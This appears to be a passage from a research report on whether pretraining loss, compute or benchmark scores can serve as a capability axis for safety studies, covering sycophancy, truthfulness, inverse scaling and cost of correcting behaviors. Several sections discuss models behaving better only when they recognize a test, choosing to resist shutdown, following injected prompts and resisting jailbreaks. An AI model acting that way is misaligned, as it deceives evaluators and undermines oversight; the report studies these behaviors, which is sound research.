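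The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a newer model. If these figures are in nats per token, the newer model gives the correct token about 16% more probability than GPT-4 does, on geometric average.

Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more between about 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not specify a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

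These figures are valuable because they come from the developer, but they can't yet be used to compare OpenAI's models with those of other companies. OpenAI measured loss on held-out parts of its internal codebase, which its competitors presumably can't use. If OpenAI shared the code for them to test on, it could end up in their training data. An independent body could reduce this risk by holding a collection of new text for testing, but developers would still have to agree on what kind of text to include.

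The thresholds are also less certain than the losses. OpenAI changed more than pretraining between GPT-4 and its 2026 models, and Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason in writing before it answers improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. The new mathematical ability may therefore come from better pretraining, better post-training or both. OpenAI could separate these effects by applying the same post-training to base models above and below 0.8 and testing them on the same problems.

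Reactions outside OpenAI were mixed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls the measure a good candidate for tracking progress and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" but says the company wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

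### Principal components of benchmark scores

Benchmark results are much easier to obtain than losses, because anyone who can use a model can test it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) builds scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any new ones.

The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few numbers per model can summarize most of the table. Principal component analysis finds these numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, and the second does the same for the differences that remain. If scores on nearly all the benchmarks rise together, the first component is close to an average. The second might separate models that are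 unusually good at mathematics from models that are unusually good at recalling facts.

The next step relates these components to compute, separately for each family of models:

S = a × log₁₀ C + b.

S is a model's position on a component, and a and b are constants for its family. The third step is to fit a sigmoid curve that predicts performance on a new task from the components. The same curve applies to all families. According to Ruan, families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities.

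As an invented example, suppose a is 2 for two families, and b is −44 for the first and −43 for the second. At 10²³ operations, the first family's model scores 2 and the second's scores 3. The first family would need 10²³·⁵ operations to score 3, so the second is about 3.2 times as efficient. This is the same calculation as for effective compute, with the first family as the reference recipe and benchmark scores in place of loss.

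The approach has two advantages over average loss. It can keep more than one component, so it can distinguish a model that is better at mathematics from one that is better at general knowledge, even if their losses are the same. It can also include post-trained models. Ruan reports that simpler benchmarks precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 perform on agentic tasks, where the model takes a series of actions. The method also predicted the benefit of prompting techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning.

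The success of these predictions doesn't show that the components cause the abilities. If strong families also tend to have better post-training for agent tasks, their benchmark scores will predict agent performance partly for that reason. A harder test would be to predict the agent performance of a model trained heavily on the benchmarks but not as an agent. Converting from compute also requires compute figures for several models in each family. These are often unavailable for closed families, though their benchmark components can be calculated without them.

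### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best when every model has scores on the same benchmarks. But researchers stop using old benchmarks once models score close to 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common. The research organization Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to compare such models. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams.

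Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, both on the same scale. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty))),

where k determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and values of k together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

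A small invented example shows how this links models that share no tests. Let k be 0.1 for both benchmarks.

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 120 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 140 |
| New | Not tested | 50% | 150 |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 120, the middle model's score of 88% on it puts the model's ability 20 points higher, at 140. The same model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts its ability 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 150. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 150, 30 points above the old model's.

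Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and a model at 150 isn't "15% more capable" than one at 130.

The comparison between the old and new models depends entirely on the models in between. If the middle model had seen the easy benchmark's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, its ability would be 130 instead of 140, and the hard benchmark's difficulty and the new model's ability would each fall by 10. The real index has many more models and tests, which limits the effect of any one error. But if developers contaminate most benchmarks over time in the same way, more data won't remove the bias.

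A single ability score also can't represent a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. Such a model's place on the index depends on the benchmarks used to test it. Adding programming benchmarks could raise the score of a model that is strongest at programming, even though the model hadn't changed.

### Choosing between the axes

The table compares the axes on the points that matter most for a study of behavior. It groups effective compute with loss because the developer measures it through loss. If the developer measures it with benchmarks instead, it belongs in the last column.

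| | Parameter count and raw compute | Loss and loss-based effective compute | Benchmark-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Rarely published | Needs token probabilities or the developer's own figures | Anyone with access can run the tests |
| Different families | Ignores differences in recipe | Needs a common text, and training data still matters | Comparable if prompts and tools match |
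| Post-training | Counts its cost at most | Misses most of its benefit | Includes its effect |
| Saturation | None | Gains shrink near an unknown minimum | Needs harder tests over time |
| Circularity | Low | Usually low | High if the behavior resembles the tests |

Even researchers with access to a closed model may not get a fair benchmark score, because the model may refuse questions about biology or computer security that it could answer. Its score then partly measures its safety training. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses, but outside researchers usually can't get that version.

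Whether a capability measure should reflect post-training depends on the research question. If a study compares how often finished assistants flatter their users, benchmark scores from those assistants measure what they can do when tested, while the base models' loss leaves out months of further training. But if the question is what pretraining contributes to flattery, loss is a better choice because benchmark scores also reflect the later stages of training.

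Saturation affects benchmarks and loss differently. On the hypothetical easy benchmark, the difference between scores of 98% and 99% corresponds to seven points of ability, so a few errors in the answer key could greatly change a strong model's estimated ability. Models are not near a similar limit on loss, but improvements in loss become so small that only precise measurement can detect them.

Circularity is the most serious problem for benchmark-based scores in safety research. Suppose a capability score is the average of five uncorrelated tests with equal variance, and one of them measures truthfulness. Truthfulness would then have a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the capability score purely because it is part of the score. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* compares safety tests with a capability score of this general kind.

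In this example, removing the truthfulness test from the score would reduce the correlation to zero. In practice, the remaining tests may still measure the same abilities. If a study measures truthfulness with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, a model needs factual knowledge and skill at multiple-choice questions to do well, and it needs both for MMLU too. A trend against the benchmark score might then show only that results on one multiple-choice test predict results on another. Loss on ordinary text is less likely to have this problem because it doesn't depend on the test format, though a model still needs factual knowledge to predict factual text.

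## Whether the argument for loss extends from abilities to dispositions

A score on MMLU or GSM8K measures what a model can do. Safety researchers also want to know what it tends to do, such as whether it flatters its users, repeats popular myths or behaves differently during a test. The case for loss would extend to these dispositions if the following argument held:

1. A model with lower loss is a better model of its training text.
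2. A model's behavior comes from its model of the text.
3. Models with equal loss therefore behave alike, in safety tests as well as in exams.

Du and colleagues claimed only that equal loss gives equal scores on 12 tests of ability, so this argument goes well beyond theirs.

### What a lower loss guarantees

For a fixed text, it is true almost by definition that lower loss means a better model:

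loss = entropy of the text + average divergence.

The divergence measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones at each point in the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the model has every probability right. The entropy is the same for all models, so a lower loss means a smaller average divergence.

But unless they predict perfectly, two models with the same average divergence can be wrong in different places, like the two that differed on the year in the sentence about the bridge.

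Real models are too far from perfect for this to help with rare situations. If the average divergence is ε and a behavior depends on a fraction f of the tokens, the average divergence on those tokens can be as high as ε/f. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.15 to 0.25 nats above the irreducible loss. If a behavior depends on one token in 100,000, the limit is at least 15,000 nats, which is too high to rule out any behavior. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats on those tokens, a developer would need a model within 0.000001 nats of the irreducible loss.

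Models with nearly equal loss can differ in what they predict well. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. The two 7-billion-parameter base models had perplexities per word of 9.86 and 9.80, a gap of 0.005 nats. The study then searched for groups of similar contexts in which one model gave the actual words clearly more probability. It found more of these groups when comparing the two families than when comparing models of different sizes, or a base model with its chat version. For example, the Llama models were better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and the OLMo models were better at predicting commas and certain uses of HTML.

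Some of the differences also appeared in what the models wrote. Tjuatja and Neubig sampled 500 texts from each of the 13-billion-parameter models and tested eight predictions about which model would use a given string more often. Six of the differences were statistically significant. The two families have different training data, so the result doesn't refute the claim for models with a shared recipe, and differences in punctuation are not a safety problem. But the result does show that models with nearly the same average loss can behave in systematically different ways.

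### The averaging objection

A base model writes by sampling from its own probabilities, so in one sense its behavior does come from its model of the text. But equal loss would imply equal behavior only if behavior depended on the overall quality of the model's predictions. As with the historical dates, predictions can change greatly in a few places without visibly changing the average loss.

Suppose a behavior turns on one token in 100,000, such as the word in a story at which an AI system either tells its owner the truth or lies. In the stories, the system tells the truth. One model gives the honest word a probability of 0.74, and another gives it 0.10. The second model's loss on these tokens is 2 nats higher, but its average loss rises by only

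2/100,000 = 0.00002 nats.

This effect is far smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports repeated runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three random samples of text, with a standard deviation in validation loss of 0.00021 to 0.00318 nats, depending on the batch size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds. The smallest of these standard deviations is ten times the effect of the behavior, and the one between seeds is more than 130 times the effect. A 2-nat change would have to affect about one token in 750 to shift the average loss by one standard deviation between seeds.

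Measuring loss more precisely wouldn't solve the problem, because the runs really do differ in how well they predict text, for reasons unrelated to the behavior. Loss on the relevant tokens alone would show the full 2 nats, but it doesn't measure general ability, just as loss on the correct answers to a test doesn't.

A small part of the training text can also have a large effect on behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the tokens, reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. They did not set out to match the models by loss, but the result illustrates how two models could predict ordinary text about equally well and still differ in what the researchers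 call their "alignment prior", a base model's tendencies when it plays a given character, such as an AI assistant.

Comparing models trained on the same corpus removes this cause but not the effect of chance. Zhao and colleagues found with MMLU that runs with similar training loss can fall into separate groups on a narrow skill. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeats the pretraining of Pythia models with different seeds and tracks gender bias as well as accuracy. Studies like this can test whether dispositions also vary by chance in the same way. If models from such runs have nearly the same loss but differ widely in a disposition, loss can't determine that disposition.

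### Dispositions that depend on broad abilities

The best reply to the averaging objection is that some dispositions depend on abilities that a model learns from the whole corpus. For instance, a model can't tailor its answers to a user's opinions if it can't work out what they are. In a simple version of this idea,

rate of behavior = A(L) × d,

where A(L) is the probability that a model with loss L can do what the behavior requires, and d is the probability that it does so when it can.

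Suppose that d is 0.5 for every model in one family. As loss falls and A rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the frequency of the behavior rises from 5% to 45%. In a second family with a d of 0.1, the frequency rises from 1% to only 9%. Loss predicts the trend within each family, but at equal loss the behavior is five times as common in the first family as in the second. The formula also assumes that d stays constant as models improve, which may not be true.

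This reply is most convincing for the imitation of common falsehoods. A popular myth appears in many documents, so learning it is part of learning to predict the text. A base model with a high loss may not have learned the myth.

Loss is more likely to track sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when the cues to the user's opinion are subtle. Even a weak model can repeat an answer the user has stated, but if the user mentions only a job and a home town, the model has to infer what such a person probably thinks, and this ability should improve as loss falls. Whether the model then agrees with the user depends on how people respond to each other in its training text, and on its post-training.

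Recognizing a test also seems to require a broad ability. To predict a document well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is, and telling a contrived scenario from a real request is a similar problem. But models trained on newer text may recognize tests better regardless of their loss, because more people have written about testing AI. A model might also recognize a test and answer as it would have otherwise, so recognition and the response to it need separate measurements.

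The reply is weak for behaviors that take little skill. Even a small model can refuse a request with a stock sentence or choose the option in which an AI system resists being shut down. For these behaviors, A is close to 1 even in weak models, so differences in behavior come almost entirely from d.

### Why lower loss can make behavior worse

Even where loss tracks a disposition, the behavior may get worse as loss falls. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) applies the term "inverse scaling" to tasks on which performance declines as loss on the original training objective improves, although it measures scale by training compute. It suggests that one cause is models imitating undesirable patterns in their training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, similarly attributes misinformation and toxicity in base models to their being trained only to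 predict text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus often contains the phrase "cracking your knuckles will give you". The next word is "arthritis", which repeats a myth, 70% of the time and "nothing" 30% of the time. The table shows the average loss on the next word for three possible models.

| Model | Probability of "arthritis" | Probability of "nothing" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
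| Weak | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Truthful | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.11 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The perfect predictor has by far the lowest loss and repeats the myth seven times as often as the weak model. On a test that offers only these two options and takes the more probable one as the model's answer, the weak model scores at chance and the perfect predictor is always wrong. Answering truthfully adds 1.5 nats to the truthful model's loss, so further pretraining on this corpus would make it more likely to repeat the myth.

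A better predictor is also more sensitive to context. If "nothing" is the next word 95% of the time after the opening of a medical review, a perfect predictor would give it a 95% probability, while a weak model might give it about the same probability as in other contexts. Lower loss therefore makes a model more faithful to whatever source the prompt suggests, which can make its answers more or less truthful depending on the prompt.

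This is consistent with the claim that equal loss means equal behavior, since two perfect predictors would repeat the myth equally often. But it means a researcher can't assume which way a disposition will change as loss falls.

### How post-training changes the meaning of the axis

So far the argument has concerned base models, but most safety tests use post-trained models, because these are what people use. Pretraining loss is measured before post-training, so a plot of an assistant's behavior against this loss pairs the behavior of the finished assistant with the loss of the base model it was developed from.

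The finished assistant's loss on ordinary text would be hard to use instead, because post-training often raises this loss even when it makes the model more useful. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found higher perplexity after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. Perplexity was higher even on chat data similar to what the models had trained on. The RLHF models also still had higher perplexity than base models after both received the same further training on each type of text.

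Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF models concentrate their probability on a few ways of writing an answer. When continuing their own text, these models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. This concentration may help a model plan a long answer, but it makes the model worse at predicting what people write.

Tjuatja and Neubig's measurements show how large the increase can be. The table converts their perplexities into changes in loss per word.

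| Model | Perplexity per word | Change in loss from 7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 9.86 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 13.91 | +0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 8.77 | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 9.80 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, preference-trained | 12.76 | +0.26 |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 8.76 | −0.11 |

Post-training raised the loss two to three times as much as nearly doubling the model's size lowered it. In a plot of both base models and assistants, loss would mostly separate the two groups, and the assistants would look much weaker. Yet Llama's 7B chat model predicted the words better than its base model did in 17 of the 26 groups of contexts that distinguished the two.

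Loss can also rise during post-training while the behavior being trained improves. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) instruction-tuned 720-million-parameter models for five passes through a collection of conversations. It saved a copy after each pass, with the learning rate lowered to zero so that every copy was a finished model. Loss on educational web pages rose with each pass, while instruction following steadily improved. Loss on new conversations from the same collection fell for two or three passes and then rose, but instruction following kept improving. So in the later passes, even loss on text similar to the post-training data ranked the models in the wrong order for instruction following.

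The gap between base models and assistants may be growing. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict the responses of more than 200,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison across three families. For Alibaba's instruction-tuned models, the average effect grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. These effects are small, and responses in experiments aren't ordinary text. But if post-training keeps moving assistants further from their base models, pretraining loss will become a poorer guide to how assistants behave.

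Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every base model the same post-training. Tice and colleagues did this and found that differences in misaligned choices persisted. But the same training can have different effects depending on the starting model. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training for consistency increased sycophancy by 19.8% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned version. Both versions had the same pretraining, so their pretraining loss couldn't have predicted the difference.

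### Ordering, matching and extrapolating

How much these objections matter depends on what a researcher uses the axis for. One use is to order models from weaker to stronger and see whether a behavior becomes more common. For this, models with lower loss on the same text only need to be generally more capable. Models with equal loss can behave differently, and an error of a few points in ability matters little if the models cover a wide range. If the models are assistants, their post-training must also be similar enough not to change their order. Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity use loss this way, as a warning of what models may be able to do.

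Researchers can also match models by loss to study the effect of something else. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss and then fine-tuned them on Spanish text. The larger models forgot less of what they had learned before, which can't be explained by a lower starting loss.

Comparing the dispositions of models matched on pretraining loss requires the sufficiency claim to hold for the abilities that affect the behavior being compared. It doesn't require models with equal loss to behave alike, and if they always did, the comparison would never find a difference. But a researcher could mistake a difference in ability for a difference in disposition. Suppose two assistants have equal pretraining loss, but one recognizes tests more often because its base model was trained on more text about AI evaluations. If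 that assistant behaves better only when it recognizes a test, a researcher might conclude that it is more honest. Measuring how often each assistant recognizes tests would help reveal the mistake.

Extrapolation, or predicting a future model's behavior from the trend in existing models, is the most demanding use. Behavior must depend on loss in a stable way, and the relationship must keep its shape at losses no model has reached yet. This can fail even for base models, and McKenzie and colleagues report tasks on which the trend reversed at larger scale. For assistants, the post-training must also stay the same. Using the formula above, a developer who expects A to reach 0.95 in the next model and d to stay at 0.5 would forecast a rate of about 48%. If new preference training halves d, the true rate will be about 24%, even if the developer predicted the model's loss exactly.

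## Experiments on safety-relevant behavior across size, compute and loss

A direct test of whether loss predicts a model's dispositions would compare models of different sizes with the same loss. Researchers have more often plotted safety-relevant behavior against parameter count, training compute or benchmark scores. These experiments can still show whether adding parameters changes a behavior in the same way as adding training tokens, and whether the behavior can change while size and general ability stay about the same.

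### Inverse scaling against compute

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. It drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. The organizers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Some of the models were private, so contestants couldn't choose examples that exploited the quirks of one public family. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every task, so the failures weren't due to ambiguous questions.

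The organizers sorted the 11 datasets by four suspected causes.

| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | The model should repeat a sentence exactly but corrects its typo |
| Imitation of bad patterns in the training data | Modus Tollens | The model fails to infer from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false |
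| An easier task distracts from the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | The model should round to significant figures but rounds to decimal places |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest the wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | The model judges a bet by its outcome instead of its expected value |

Few of these tasks measure a disposition in the ordinary sense. Prompt Injection comes closest to a practical safety problem because it tests whether a model follows an instruction hidden in text that it should only process.

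McKenzie and colleagues plotted performance against training compute because they considered it a better guide to a model's quality than parameter count. They warn that comparing different model families by compute can mislead, since developers divide compute differently between parameters and data. Plotting against loss could help. Suppose one family starts to fail at 10²¹ training operations and another at 10²², but both do so at the same loss on a common text. The tenfold difference then reflects how efficiently the developers trained their models.

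Plotting performance against loss instead of size or compute would help less within a model family. If every larger model also has a lower loss, the points stay in the same order and only their spacing changes, so any reversal in performance remains. On Prompt Injection, for example, performance first improved with compute and then got worse. On several other tasks, performance fell as models grew, then recovered in Google's largest PaLM models.

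### Effects of parameters and tokens

Within a family, a researcher can separate size from length of training by testing checkpoints. If behavior is some function f of loss alone, the chain rule gives the effects of more parameters and more tokens:

effect of log N = f′(L) × (change in L per unit of log N)

effect of log D = f′(L) × (change in L per unit of log D).

If a behavior depends on parameters and tokens only through the loss, as f(L), then adding more of either must change the behavior in the same direction, because both lower the loss. The ratio of the two effects must also be the same for every behavior at a given size and number of tokens, because the slope f′(L) cancels when one effect is divided by the other.

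Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, collected data that allow a rough version of this test. They tested the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. The 12 tasks were ten of the prize-winning datasets and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models prefer true statements to popular misconceptions. For each task, they regressed accuracy on the logarithms of parameter count and token count, and on their interaction.

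Parameters and tokens both had statistically significant effects on accuracy on six tasks, and the two effects had the same sign on each task. The table gives their t-values, the estimated effects divided by their standard errors. A negative value means that accuracy fell. Michaelov and Bergen tested every size at the same checkpoints and standardized the variables, so the two standard errors for a task should be about equal. The ratio of the t-values therefore approximates the ratio of the effects.

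| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | −10.90 | −11.45 | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | −24.72 | −23.89 | 1.03 |
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | 0.89 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | 0.90 |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | 0.91 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | 0.33 |

Five of the ratios are close together, as expected if a single quantity drives all five behaviors, but that quantity could be compute just as well as loss. If behavior depended only on compute, the ratio would be about 1.1 on this grid, because the sizes are spread slightly more widely than the token counts. If accuracy changed in proportion to loss, the ratio would be 1.2 under the Chinchilla formula, or 1.4 with the re-fit constants. The observed ratios are a little below all three figures. The high learning rate at early checkpoints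 may explain this, since it adds loss that disappears by the end of the run, which exaggerates the benefit of more tokens.

The exception is Pattern Match Suppression, in which the model has to break a pattern such as "A, B, A, B, A" when the prompt asks for an unexpected ending. More tokens reduced accuracy about three times as much as more parameters did. Larger models may resist the pattern better than smaller ones at the same loss, which would offset part of the harm from lower loss. A curve that bends more than once could also produce this difference, because a linear regression averages over the bends. On the other six tasks neither effect was significant, so the ratio between them is not useful. The 64 results come from only eight training runs, so the t-values overstate how certain the effects are.

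On five tasks, including both versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell faster during training in larger models. This doesn't establish that size has its own effect, because a loss threshold would produce the same pattern. For example, if accuracy starts to fall only when loss drops below 2.5, a small model that finishes training at 2.6 never gets worse, while a large model that passes 2.5 early gets worse for the rest of its run. On Resisting Correction, only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in training, after being among the best.

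Michaelov and Bergen also describe McKenzie and colleagues' results for Anthropic models trained on 400 billion tokens. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models began to decline on three tasks where Pythia had shown no clear trend, and only the largest model declined on Resisting Correction. This fits the idea that different failures begin at different losses. Testing this would require measuring the loss at which each decline began in both families.

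### Safety benchmarks and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied models from many families to find which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, for 27 base models and 26 chat models. They standardized the scores on each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, then used each model's score on the first principal component as its capability score. This component accounted for 78% of the variance in benchmark scores among base models and 71% among chat models.

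They then ranked the models by capability score, by training compute and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. Compute figures were available for 21 of the chat models. The table covers chat models. Higher safety scores in it always mean safer behavior, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
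|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventures | −0.50 | −0.32 |
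| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The benchmarks that measure knowledge have the strongest correlations with capability, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what models know about ethics correlate more strongly with capability than tests of how models behave, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. Sycophancy, for example, is a behavioral tendency but still has a fairly strong correlation with capability.

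Using loss instead of compute would probably change few of these trends, and it is unlikely to reveal a strong trend where compute shows almost none across a wide range of models. Among base models, the capability score and compute had a rank correlation of 0.965. If loss were as strongly correlated with compute, its correlation with a benchmark unrelated to compute could be at most √(1 − 0.965²), or 0.26. For CrowS-Pairs, which has a correlation of 0.03 with compute, the limit would be 0.29. This argument depends on loss following compute that closely in the same set of models, which Ren and colleagues didn't test.

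The correlations also can't show why sycophancy rises. The more capable models in the study came from different developers and received different post-training. However, the correlation between sycophancy scores and capability was almost the same in base models (−0.66), so chat training can't be the whole explanation.

### The same test with opposite trends

Results on TruthfulQA make it hard to assume that all model families follow the same curve. Accuracy fell as Pythia models became larger and trained for longer, but it rose with capability across Ren and colleagues' base models (correlation 0.70). In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) found that the share of false answers from base models in Alibaba's recent Qwen2.5 family fell from 53% at 0.5 billion parameters to 12% at 72 billion.

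Larger models are usually said to be more truthful because of chat training, but that doesn't account for the difference here, since all three results come from base models. Truthfulness may follow a U-shaped curve as loss falls, with models first learning popular myths and later learning to recognize contexts that call for the truth. Pythia would then be on the declining part of the curve and the larger Qwen models on the rising part.

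The difference could also come from the test format or the training text. Michaelov and Bergen compared the probabilities of the answers' text, whereas Canale presented two lettered options and compared the probabilities of the letters. TruthfulQA is old enough that its questions might have appeared in the training data of the models Canale tested, and Canale didn't check for this.

Measuring both families' loss on the same new text would help distinguish these explanations. If Pythia's strongest models and Qwen's weakest have similar losses but their trends run in opposite directions, a single curve can't fit both. If every Qwen model has a lower loss than every Pythia model, a U-shaped curve remains possible. The researcher would also need to use the same question format for both families, since the format alone might cause the reversal.

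### Tendencies and the cost of correcting them

Canale's main question was how much training it takes to correct an unwanted behavior as models grow. The study is the work of a single researcher, and other groups have not yet repeated it, but Canale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiments. It models the cost of correction as

B(N) = a × N^α,

where B is the compute needed to bring a behavior below a fixed target. If α is less than 1, the cost grows more slowly than the model. A value of 0.5, for instance, means that a model 100 times as large needs ten times as much compute for the correction.

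Canale trained small add-on modules, called adapters, on base models of seven sizes and counted the examples needed to reach each of three target behaviors: agreeing with a view the user had stated, choosing a false answer on TruthfulQA, and choosing risky answers to questions about power, survival, wealth and accepting correction. A run succeeded only if the model's MMLU score stayed within two points of its starting value.

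| Behavior | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky answers | Between 37% and 48%, with no clear trend | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

With these exponents, a model ten times larger would need about 6.8 times as much compute to correct sycophancy, 3.0 times as much to correct risky answers and slightly less than 3.0 times as much to correct false ones. The sycophancy exponent includes two extra runs at the largest size, which Canale added after the first run at that size gave an erratic result. The study classifies this exponent as undetermined because its interval includes 1.

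How often a behavior occurs and how many examples it takes to correct can follow different trends as models grow. The largest model almost always agreed with the user, yet it didn't need more correction examples than smaller models. Risky answers were about equally common at every size, but larger models needed fewer examples to correct them. A study that measures only how often a behavior occurs could therefore give a poor idea of how hard it is to train away.

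Some of these trends are less certain than the intervals suggest. Larger models started with fewer false answers, so they were already closer to the 10% target. When Canale instead measured how much training it took to halve each model's own rate, the exponent for false answers rose from a comparably measured 0.09 to 0.57, with a wide interval. The 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 questions. In a second model family, Qwen3, both exponents Canale measured were again below 1, but the result for risky answers depended on the smallest model.

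The three behaviors would not follow one trend if they were plotted against loss instead of size. If larger Qwen2.5 models have lower losses, sycophancy rises and false answers fall as loss decreases. This is consistent with the sufficiency claim, but it means no single curve can show how "alignment" changes with loss.

However, the exponents would change if the results were plotted against loss instead of parameter count, and they would be harder to estimate. For models trained on equal amounts of data, the part of the loss due to finite size shrinks as N^−0.34 under the published Chinchilla constants. A quantity that grows as N^0.48 therefore grows as that part of the loss to the power −1.4. Fitting this curve requires knowing the loss at unlimited size, and a small error in that value matters most for the largest models. Using parameter count avoids this problem, but Canale acknowledges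 that the Qwen2.5 models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so the trends aren't effects of size alone.

Canale also reanalyzed data from Howe and others, who had trained Pythia classifiers to resist adversarial attacks. The attack searches for a string of text that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. In the main task, detecting spam, the classifiers had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to bring the attack's success rate to 10% or less grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest classifier was about 340 times the size of the smallest but needed about 33 times as much compute.

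Every Pythia model had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute was proportional to size, and loss almost certainly fell with size. The experiment therefore can't show which of the three drives robustness. The number of training rounds also varied, from 60 for the smallest classifier to 5 for the largest. Among the four smallest classifiers, which had 60 rounds each, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

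### Trends that reverse between settings

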